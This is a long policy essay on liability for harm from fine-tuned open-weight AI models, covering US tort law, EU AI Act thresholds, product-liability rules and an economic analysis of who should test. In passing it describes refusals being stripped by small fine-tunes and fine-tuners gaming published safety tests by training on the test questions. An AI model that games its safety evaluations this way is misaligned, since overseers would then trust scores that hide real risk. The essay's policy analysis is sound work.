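The disclaimer and the terms around it are most effective against the fine-tuner. Suppose the heater manufacturer pays its burned customer $200,000, spends $50,000 replacing the chatbot, and wants the original developer to share the cost. The $50,000 is a purely economic loss, so the manufacturer would need a warranty to recover it, and it has none. Many states would let it seek a contribution to the $200,000 if the developer was also legally responsible for the injury. If a jury put 20% of the fault on the developer, the contribution would be $40,000. But a court would probably enforce a clear term between two businesses that shifted this cost back to the manufacturer, such as the indemnity in Meta's Llama 4 licence.

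The customer has no contract with the developer, so the developer's disclaimer shouldn't defeat a claim for the burn. The manufacturer is still the easier target, because it chose the transcripts and could have tested the result. The customer also wouldn't have to explain what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge human error without understanding the brain, and can look at a company's policies and testing instead. The manufacturer would reply that the customer chose to bypass a safety cut-off, and in most states that would reduce the damages or even defeat the claim.

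The customer must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Failing to run a test isn't enough if the test would have changed nothing. If the original model refuses to explain how to bypass the cut-off and only the derivative complies, the customer must argue that the original's refusals were too fragile or that the developer should have warned the manufacturer. It is hard to prove that the manufacturer would have heeded a warning, but Ramakrishnan notes that courts often presume that people heed adequate ones.

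Now suppose the heater catches fire and burns a neighbour who never used the chatbot, agreed to no terms and did nothing wrong. If the chatbot counts as a product, many states extend strict liability to foreseeable bystanders. Florida did so in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), after a reversing road grader hit a woman who was crossing a street under construction. The neighbour's claim against the developer is weakest on causation, because the chain of events runs through the manufacturer's training and the customer's decision to tamper with the heater. Florida's negligence law, as applied in *Garcia*, requires a foreseeable risk that the defendant was in a position to control, and an open-weight developer has that control before release but very little afterwards.

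No American court appears to have ruled on harm from a derivative that someone else fine-tuned. According to Lawfare, product liability law still has to confront the responsibility of a later parts manufacturer or an end user. *Garcia* came close because the plaintiff alleged that Google had initially built the underlying model, but the judge analysed Google as a component supplier and did not discuss modification. A court could follow *Robinson* and treat fine-tuning as the fine-tuner's responsibility, or follow *Soler* and ask whether the developer should have expected the damage. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses and harms call for different rules, so one answer may not cover both a customer-service chatbot and a model stripped of its refusals. Plaintiffs may avoid the issue by suing only the fine-tuner when it is a solvent company. If the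 fine-tuner is an anonymous account on Hugging Face, the original developer may be the only defendant worth suing.

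## Statutes that assign duties to those who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act has rules assigning responsibility for modified models, but an ordinary fine-tune is far too small to trigger most of them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive matters more for disclaimers, because it stops companies from using contracts to avoid liability to injured people. American legislators have mostly left the courts to decide modifiers' responsibilities, although a vetoed Californian bill would have given original developers duties covering nearly every derivative of their largest models.

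### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. Most duties fall on the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge.

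The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply these rules. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

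The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires model testing only under its systemic-risk duties. Providers of smaller models have to document their evaluations, but the Act doesn't require them to run any.

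### The one-third test

The Act doesn't specify when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. In the guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it compares the computing power used for the modification with the amount used to train the original:

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

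A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model trains on. Fine-tuning doesn't change N, so N cancels out of the comparison. A fine-tuner therefore meets the test only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, counting repeated passes.

Suppose the heater manufacturer starts with a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

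6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

and a third of that is 9 × 10^23. The manufacturer trains on 20,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, which makes 60 million tokens and about 1.1 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 83,000 times too little. To become a provider on this test, the manufacturer would need 5 trillion tokens of customer service.

If the fine-tuner can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The heater manufacturer's total would still be about 3,000 times below the lower figure.

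The fallback almost always makes the test stricter, because most models used more compute than the threshold required. If the original model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, a fine-tuner who knows this becomes a provider at about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, but one who can't find out becomes a provider at a fifth of that. Original developers who keep their training compute secret may therefore push duties onto the companies that build on their models.

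The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* likewise states that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Cursor's Composer 2 is an exception. Based on a figure from its vice president, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the Kimi base model had needed, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor would probably also have to count the base model's compute towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, which Composer 2 would then cross if the base alone had taken more than 2.5 × 10^24. Cursor could argue that a coding model is not general-purpose, since the guidelines exclude models that are competent at only a narrow set of tasks.

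Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't explain whether one company's successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. The same problem arises when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 20% of the original's training compute, the last model has had 60% more compute than the original, but no company has reached the one-third threshold.

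### Who has to test an ordinary fine-tune

A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed and summarise the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the derivative is presumed to have it too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and evaluate the derivative.

Below the threshold, the Act's rules on models impose no duties on the fine-tuner. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model's compliance, unless the fine-tuner markets it under its own name. But the Act doesn't require fine-tuners to tell the original provider what they changed. If Orrick's reading means the original provider must update its documentation for every derivative, it is unworkable for open-weight models, since Qwen alone gains about 200 derivatives a day.

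For models with systemic risk, a more practical reading is that the original provider's risk assessment should cover the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI did something similar when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. The European Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That implies the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least in general terms. The guidelines don't state this reading explicitly, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

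For the heater manufacturer's model, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, the rules on models don't oblige anyone to check whether the refusals survived.

### What an open-source licence can require

The original developer could try to fill this gap by contract. Orrick suggests that licences require fine-tuners to report their modifications, allow audits, supply documentation and cover any fines they cause. MIPS Technologies and ARM imposed similar terms on their licensees.

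They could, however, disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission grants the exemption only if anyone may access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it expects providers to allow modification without payment "or other restrictions".

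A duty to retest before release looks like such a restriction. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms, but it describes them as limits on using a model in dangerous applications, so it's unclear whether a testing requirement qualifies. A developer could avoid the problem by recommending the tests instead of requiring them, as Meta does.

MIT and Apache 2.0 should meet the conditions for the exemption. The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo probably don't, because they require a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the models, and the Commission lists extra licensing above a certain scale as disqualifying. Losing the exemption may be tolerable, since it mostly means more paperwork. Developers of models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, so it gives them no reason to avoid adding a retesting duty.

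### When a change of purpose creates the duty

The rules on systems use different triggers. They are strictest for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as choosing job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, its online text of that provision, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

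- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The two companies can agree to divide the duties differently after a change of name. Article 25 has no such exception for a substantial modification or a change of purpose, so a contract can't stop the modifier from becoming the provider in those cases, though the modifier can still negotiate for money or help.

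No minimum amount of compute applies here. If the heater manufacturer used its model to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even without fine-tuning the model. It would then need to carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The burned customer gets no such protection, because a support chatbot on a website probably isn't a safety component of the heater, although one that could switch off the heater's safety cut-off might be.

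A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, the modification is likely to be substantial. Retraining the tool each year on new applications is harder to classify, even though it might shift the results for some groups.

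The provider has some control over which changes count, because it can foresee more of them in a broader initial assessment. General-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare with, so this test works poorly for them. Schnurr expects the Commission to publish guidelines, and suggests lists of changes that do and don't count.

EU product guidance allows a modifier to skip tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. This suits the bus controller but is risky for a fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuner can't prove which aspects were unaffected. Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The provider of the scoring system recalibrates the scores as planned, so the update doesn't count as substantial, but the other systems now receive inputs they weren't tested on.

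### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment left the duties of general-purpose model providers unchanged, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and other regulated products.

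Systems marketed before those dates are mostly exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A company might therefore avoid fixing an old system in case the fix counts as a substantial modification.

The Omnibus also specified the help that an initial provider owes a company that takes over as provider. The initial provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exception is the closest match in the Act to Wikipedia's claim about chip vendors, since it lets the original supplier refuse support for a changed product. Amazon may have had this rule in mind when it stated that it didn't design or test Ergo for high-risk uses. But the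 rule covers systems, and Ergo's weights on their own are a model.

Another Omnibus amendment affects open-weight developers more directly. It added AI models to the list of parts whose suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and assistance they will give. The exception for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. Moonshot AI could sign such an agreement with a commercial partner, but it can't negotiate with everyone who downloads its weights. A licence might serve as the agreement if it described the assistance, but common licences don't.

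Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such output, or if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. The original provider must therefore prepare for users who try to get round the safeguards, but apparently not for those who rebuild the system. The Omnibus doesn't define "significant", and the boundary is likely to be disputed because a small LoRA adapter takes little effort to add but can change a great deal.

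### The Product Liability Directive

None of these rules compensates an injured person, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive 2024/2853) provides for compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, so that version may remain under the old rules, while a substantially modified derivative released in 2027 would come under the new ones.

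Article 4 of the directive defines software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, extend this definition to online services and treat AI providers as manufacturers. They also exclude pure information, such as the contents of an e-book. The chatbot's owner might argue that the heater customer is complaining about information, but a chatbot that composes its own answers is not much like a book.

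Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, counts as its manufacturer. Product-safety law decides what is substantial if it has a threshold. Otherwise, a modification has to meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
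2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The heater fine-tune seems to meet the second condition, since the chatbot now explains how to bypass a cut-off. Whether it meets the first depends on the developer's risk assessment. If the developer predicted there that customer-service training would weaken refusals, the modification might not be substantial. The manufacturer would probably be liable anyway, because it sells the chatbot under its own name.

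Article 11 gives the modifier a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. The licensee that widened the bus controller's counter could use this defence for a fault in the untouched bus-sharing logic. A fine-tuner can't easily point to an untouched part of a model, but might show that the original model gave the same dangerous answer.

The original developer's best defence, also in Article 11, is that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and Article 4 defines control to include modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An open-weight licence expressly permits modification, and a court could read that as consent, which would leave the developer responsible for defects that fine-tuners introduce.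 But under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect an add-on component doesn't amount to consent. A general permission to modify the product itself falls somewhere between that and clear consent, and the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

If the court finds consent, a vendor that forbids edits, as Xilinx does, would be in a stronger position than one that invites them.

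Article 15 bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability under the directive towards the injured person. An "as is" clause is therefore no defence against the burned customer, even if the customer clicked to accept it. Article 12 makes liable companies jointly responsible, so a customer with €200,000 of damages could collect the full amount from either the manufacturer or, if it is also liable, the developer. The company that pays can then seek a share from the other. An indemnity such as Meta's in the Llama 4 licence may still decide who bears the cost, but it is worth little if the manufacturer is bankrupt.

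Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so the manufacturer can't use it to recover the cost of replacing its chatbot. National contract law still governs disclaimers between businesses.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model for free should be exempt. If the heater manufacturer builds that model into its chatbot, the manufacturer can be liable under the recitals, but the hobbyist can't. The position of a company such as Meta is less certain. The recitals treat supply in exchange for money, or for personal data used for most purposes, as commercial, but they don't settle whether a free release that helps sell something else is also commercial.

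### American statutes and bills

California's SB 1047 would have dealt with derivatives most directly. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuner would have become the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned below that threshold would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and such derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

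SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was 30% of its main threshold, close to the Commission's one-third. The Commission leaves responsibility for smaller fine-tunes unclear, whereas SB 1047 would have given the original developer a duty of care that covered them. That duty would have applied only to harms far more serious than a burned hand. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to users in return for access.

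Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the duty of care for derivatives. Large developers must report on each new frontier model, including substantially modified versions of their own models. They must also publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial. Compute used for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself, so hardly any fine-tuner of an open-weight model would qualify.

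Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have covered one type of derivative, a model trained to imitate a frontier model's outputs at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

AB 316, another Californian law in force since January 2026, applies to AI of any size. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no duty to test, and it leaves other defences intact, including arguments about causation and other people's fault. The heater manufacturer could therefore still blame the original developer for fragile refusals, but it couldn't argue that the chatbot acted autonomously.

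The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A company that deploys an AI product would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product. The bill would also restrict developers' use of contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

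### Compute, purpose and risk

The triggers in these laws pick out quite different modifications. The table applies three European ones to four cases.

| Case | Uses more than a third of the original's compute | Makes the system high-risk by changing its purpose | Increases the risk in an unforeseen way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater chatbot trained on obliging transcripts | No | Probably not | Probably |
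| Capable model whose refusals someone removes with 100 examples | No | No | Yes, unless the developer foresaw it |
| Retraining on the scale of Composer 2 | Yes | Only if sold for a listed purpose | Unknown without tests |
| Unmodified model sold for ranking job applicants | No | Yes | Possibly, through the new use |

Compute is the easiest trigger to check, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that it is a poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals. Changes that take little compute can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues, in which most of the techniques for improving a finished model raised its scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

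A purpose trigger puts the duty on the company that knows how people will use the system. It would have met Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a model is used. However, it depends on a list of covered uses, and the EU's list doesn't include a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about heaters.

Risk is the most relevant criterion, but a fine-tuner can't tell whether its training increased the risk until it has tested the derivative. A law that required testing only after an increase in risk would therefore excuse fine-tuners who never tested. Williams and colleagues suggest combining specific criteria, such as an amount of compute, with a general one, such as having reason to believe that a modification creates unacceptable risk. For refusals, a simpler first step would be to have every commercial fine-tuner rerun a short set of tests published by the original developer,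 and to reserve the heavier duties for derivatives that do badly on them.

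## Who can prevent the harm at least cost

The laws on modified models assign responsibility by computing power, purpose or risk. Economists who study accidents ask instead who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That is often the fine-tuner, who can test the finished model and knows what it is for. But many fine-tuners have little reason to pay for tests, and the original developer could make testing cheaper for all of them. The economic case for a disclaimer is therefore much stronger if the developer also supplies the tests.

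### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that, justice aside, accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Spending $100 to prevent $60 of expected harm raises that total. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the resulting rule in a survey of the economics of liability. When any one of several parties could prevent an accident alone, a court should put the loss on the party that could do so at the least cost. This "cheapest cost avoider" may be the injurer, the victim or a third party.

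Sometimes nobody knows who can prevent the harm at least cost. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act (*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, 1972). For a closed model, that may well be the developer, which can refuse risky fine-tuning or charge more for it. An open-weight developer has no price to raise and often doesn't know who its fine-tuners are, so the argument for making it pay is weaker.

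Calabresi and Melamed also treat efficiency as only one reason for choosing a rule, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. The heater customer could have avoided the burn without spending anything, by leaving the cut-off alone, but many people would still want the manufacturer to pay something.

### When a contract is enough

If the parties can bargain cheaply, it matters less which of them the law first holds responsible for a loss, because they can pay whoever is best placed to prevent it. ARM and Marvell were close to this situation. Both were established companies that knew who they were dealing with and shared test logs, and a faulty core would mostly have cost them money rather than injured outsiders.

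Information is the hardest of these conditions to meet. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's model, sellers take the right amount of care even without liability if customers know exactly how risky each product is. Customers then treat the expected cost of accidents as part of the price. If they can't judge the risk, sellers earn nothing extra by making a product safer.

A heater manufacturer choosing between two free models can't judge how well each model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, for instance, gives no figure for this after fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts. A developer that published such figures would give cautious companies a reason to choose its model, without a change in the law.

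The other conditions are often not met either. The person behind an anonymous Hugging Face account may have no money, and the person harmed took no part in the bargain.

### A thousand derivatives

In an invented example, a developer releases a model and 1,000 companies fine-tune it. Each derivative has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Re-testing a derivative and fixing any problems found costs $5,000 and cuts the chance to 0.2%. The developer could instead spend $4 million once on a safeguard that survives fine-tuning well enough to cut the chance to 0.5% for every derivative.

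The last row of the table depends on one more assumption, that the safeguard also halves the risk of a re-tested derivative, from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Precaution | Cost of prevention | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| All fine-tuners re-test | $5m | $2m | $7m |
| Safeguard alone | $4m | $5m | $9m |
| Both | $9m | $1m | $10m |

Re-testing is the cheapest option if everyone does it. If only a share s of the fine-tuners re-test, the total in millions of dollars is

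10 − 3s

because each re-test costs $5,000 and prevents $8,000 of expected harm. The safeguard's total is 9, so it beats re-testing alone when s is below one third. Few derivatives' model cards mention safety at all, so a low share is easy to imagine.

Adding the safeguard and re-testing is no better than doing neither. Once the safeguard is in place, a re-test prevents only $4,000 of expected harm and still costs $5,000. Real precautions may overlap less than these do, but the example shows why telling every party to take every precaution can be poor advice.

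The number of derivatives also matters, because the developer pays for the safeguard only once. With N derivatives, the safeguard costs $4 million plus $5,000 × N in expected harm, while re-testing every derivative costs $7,000 × N. Above 2,000 derivatives, the safeguard costs less, even if every fine-tuner would have tested. A very popular model could therefore justify much more work by its developer than an obscure one.

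All this assumes the safeguard works, but researchers have so far broken such defences quickly. If the $4 million safeguard cut the risk only to 0.8%, the total cost would be $12 million, more than doing nothing would cost. The safeguard has to bring the risk below 0.6% to be worth buying, and below 0.3% to cost less overall than universal re-testing.

The developer could also spend money on making tests cheaper. Suppose it pays $500,000 to write a good set of tests and a tool that runs them, and the cost of a re-test falls from $5,000 to $1,000. If everyone re-tests, the total is

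$0.5m + $1m + $2m = $3.5m

which is half the previous best. This option beats the safeguard as soon as about 21% of fine-tuners take part. The figures are generous, since finding a fault is easier to automate than fixing it, but writing the same test once is clearly cheaper than having 1,000 companies each write their own.

### Why a fine-tuner might not test

A fine-tuner that expects to pay for any harm in full has good reason to re-test, because $5,000 saves it $8,000 on average. One that can't pay in full has less reason. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Under strict liability, a fine-tuner with assets A gains from re-testing only if

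0.008 × A > $5,000

so A must be more than $625,000. A start-up with $400,000 would do better, in purely financial terms, to skip the test and risk bankruptcy.

Shavell found that a negligence rule suffers less from this problem. If a court accepts re-testing as reasonable care, a fine-tuner that re-tests is not liable even in the 0.2% of cases where harm still occurs. Spending $5,000 on re-testing then removes a 1% risk of losing everything, so it pays for any fine-tuner with more than $500,000 in assets. Cutting the cost of a test to $1,000 has a much larger effect than changing the liability rule, lowering the threshold to $125,000 under strict liability and $100,000 under negligence.

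Some fine-tuners have money but never appear in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and separate it from inability to pay. If victims could identify the fine-tuner only half the time, a $5,000 re-test would save it just $4,000 in expected damages. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a standard remedy of doubling the damages when only half of victims recover. That works against a large company that hides its involvement, but not against a fine-tuner that couldn't pay the original damages.

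Sharing the loss can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a party with no exposure will invest too little in prevention, which suggests that the developer and the fine-tuner should both pay something. But if strict liability charged each party half of every loss, the fine-tuner would again save only $4,000 by re-testing. Schäfer and Schönenberger's survey suggests using a negligence rule here. Each party then takes proper care because it would bear the whole loss if it were the only one that failed to.

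Courts would still have to decide what proper care is. Under a test from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. On these figures, a fine-tuner that doesn't re-test is negligent. If no fine-tuners re-test, the developer's $4 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the safeguard out. If they all re-test, the safeguard would prevent only $1 million of harm, so leaving it out isn't negligent. A developer that leaves it out because it expects fine-tuners to re-test therefore needs some evidence that they do.

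### Proposals for dividing the work

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for both original developers and fine-tuners. When governments regulate original developers, Williams and colleagues would have them require those developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. Duties on fine-tuners would come later, if monitoring shows that modified models cause enough harm, partly because compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. But if rules covered only original developers, regulators could not act against a dangerous derivative, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is barred from doing itself. Williams and colleagues concede that many possible duties on original developers, such as monitoring what customers do, are impractical for open models.

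Their sketch of a later rule for fine-tuners covers only models that are already regulated, and only fine-tuners who knowingly weaken safeguards significantly or have other reason to believe the risk has become unacceptable. Those fine-tuners would have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have dealt with it. This is a sensible way to deal with people who strip the refusals from a powerful model, but it would not cover the heater manufacturer, which uses a modest model and doesn't suspect a problem.

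Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers control training, testing and release. Hosting sites control what they display about a model's origin, and product builders control what the system can reach and which actions need human approval. Users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers must be licensed, and bars can lose their licences. He thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

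The party in control is a good first guess at the cheapest avoider, and a court can often establish who had control from ordinary records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends dividing an AI system into layers and holding whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. This works less well inside a fine-tuned model, because two companies have shaped the same set of weights and there is no separate layer to assign to each.

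The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024 and drew up a list of 15 tasks. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives original developers a primary role in 12 of them, including safety evaluations, guidance for later users and durable safeguards. It gives fine-tuners a primary role in only one, adding safety measures suited to their own use, and a supporting role in seven others. A fine-tuner that also runs the finished application, as the heater manufacturer does, has more to do, such as monitoring for misuse.

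That division seems to give fine-tuners too little responsibility for testing. It gives the original developer the main role in evaluating safety, although only the fine-tuners have the fine-tuned model. The Partnership on AI does expect that policymakers will need to pay closer attention to fine-tuners as their part of the industry matures. It also wants rules to cover both reckless use and deliberate misuse, a distinction that fits the heater case well.

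Defenders of open release worry about rules that make the original developer pay for harm others cause. A 2023 brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. According to *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an essay about the brief, such liability would amount to "a de facto ban".

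In the example of the thousand derivatives, if the developer had to pay for all the harm, releasing the model for free would cost it at least $9 million, which it couldn't recover from people who download the weights for nothing. It might keep the model closed even if the release were worth $50 million to everyone else. This is a strong argument against open-ended liability, but a much weaker one against asking the developer to spend $500,000 on tests.

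In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, published a letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). If only fine-tuners were liable, a victim who couldn't trace a modified model to its fine-tuner would have nobody to sue.

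### A conditional disclaimer for models

MIPS Technologies let Cavium edit a core if the result passed MIPS's tests and gave up the core's name. A similar clause for a model could have four terms:

1. The developer publishes its safety tests, the settings it used and the released model's scores.
2. Anyone who offers a derivative to customers or the public reruns the tests on the final version and publishes the results beside the original's.
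3. The derivative has its own name, with a line such as "fine-tuned from Muse Glimmer".
4. The fine-tuner records which version it started from, what data and settings it used, and what it changed afterwards.

The developer would disclaim the derivative's behaviour. In return, it would promise that the released model reproduces the published scores within a stated margin.

Without that promise, the fine-tuner would gain nothing from the clause. Cavium accepted MIPS's conditions because it couldn't lawfully sell modified cores otherwise. A fine-tuner can already modify an Apache-licensed model without testing it, and has no warranty to lose. The developer could also offer a mark, such as "tested with the Glimmer safety suite", to fine-tuners who publish their test results. Trademark law would protect the mark even against someone who never agreed to the licence, and even if copyright turns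 out not to cover weights.

Much of this is already in Williams and colleagues' voluntary guidance. They want original developers to recommend tests and keep clear version numbers, and fine-tuners to update the technical documentation. However, they ask for a risk assessment only if the fine-tuner suspects that a modification has increased risk, whereas the second term above makes testing routine.

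A pass mark would be harder to set for fine-tuned models than it was for MIPS. A processor either executes an instruction correctly or it doesn't, but a model for pharmacists should answer questions about drug doses that a general chatbot might refuse. Publishing both sets of scores would usually be enough, though a few subjects, such as weapons, would need fixed limits.

Published tests are also easy to game. A fine-tuner could add the test questions to its training data, each followed by a polite refusal, and score perfectly. The developer could keep some questions private and run them itself, but it would then need access to the fine-tuned models, which some companies will refuse to give.

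No general list of tests will cover everything. Meta may never think to ask about the safety cut-offs on heaters, but the heater manufacturer knows that customers ask about them and could write 50 test questions in an afternoon. The manufacturer can therefore prevent this harm at least cost. The clause should ask fine-tuners to add tests for their own trade.

### Who would enforce it

The original developer is the obvious party to enforce the licence, but it probably won't be keen to do so. According to the Partnership on AI, typically only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and someone may have to fund the work. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing by suing a small company that skipped a test. It might prefer not to know about bad derivatives, in case a court later asks why it did nothing. It could also lose the EU's open-source exemption if it made the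 tests compulsory.

Hosting sites are better placed to prevent harm from published models. Hugging Face could ask every uploader for the parent model and the test results, and show "not re-tested" on the page if the uploader gives no results. This would cost little and wouldn't block anyone. The Partnership on AI also considers a full review before upload, but warns that it would be a poor fit for fast, iterative work and might turn a neutral host into a publisher. Either way, a host can't see the chatbot that a heater manufacturer runs on its own servers.

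Business customers can enforce the clause themselves by refusing to buy a fine-tuned model without its test results. They have more bargaining power than members of the public and can put the requirement in a contract.

Courts may matter most for private derivatives, because an injured person can sue for negligence without relying on the licence. If the developer published a $1,000 test and the manufacturer didn't run it, a jury could easily find the manufacturer careless. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that official guidance could influence what courts treat as reasonable care. A conditional disclaimer might work even if no developer ever enforces it, because fine-tuners who ignore the standard it sets would risk liability.

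### Insurance, paid editions and a common fund

Insurers could also enforce testing if they can see whether it happened. Before the insurer's own costs, a fair premium for one of the thousand derivatives would be $10,000 without a re-test and $2,000 with one. The $8,000 discount is more than the $5,000 cost of the test, so an insured fine-tuner would test. If the insurer can't tell who tested, it must charge everyone the same premium, and fine-tuners gain nothing by testing.

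In Shavell's analysis, insurers can easily reward a safety device they can inspect, but struggle to reward behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its staff. A standard test with published scores is more like the device, because an insurer could rerun it on the fine-tuned model before setting the premium.

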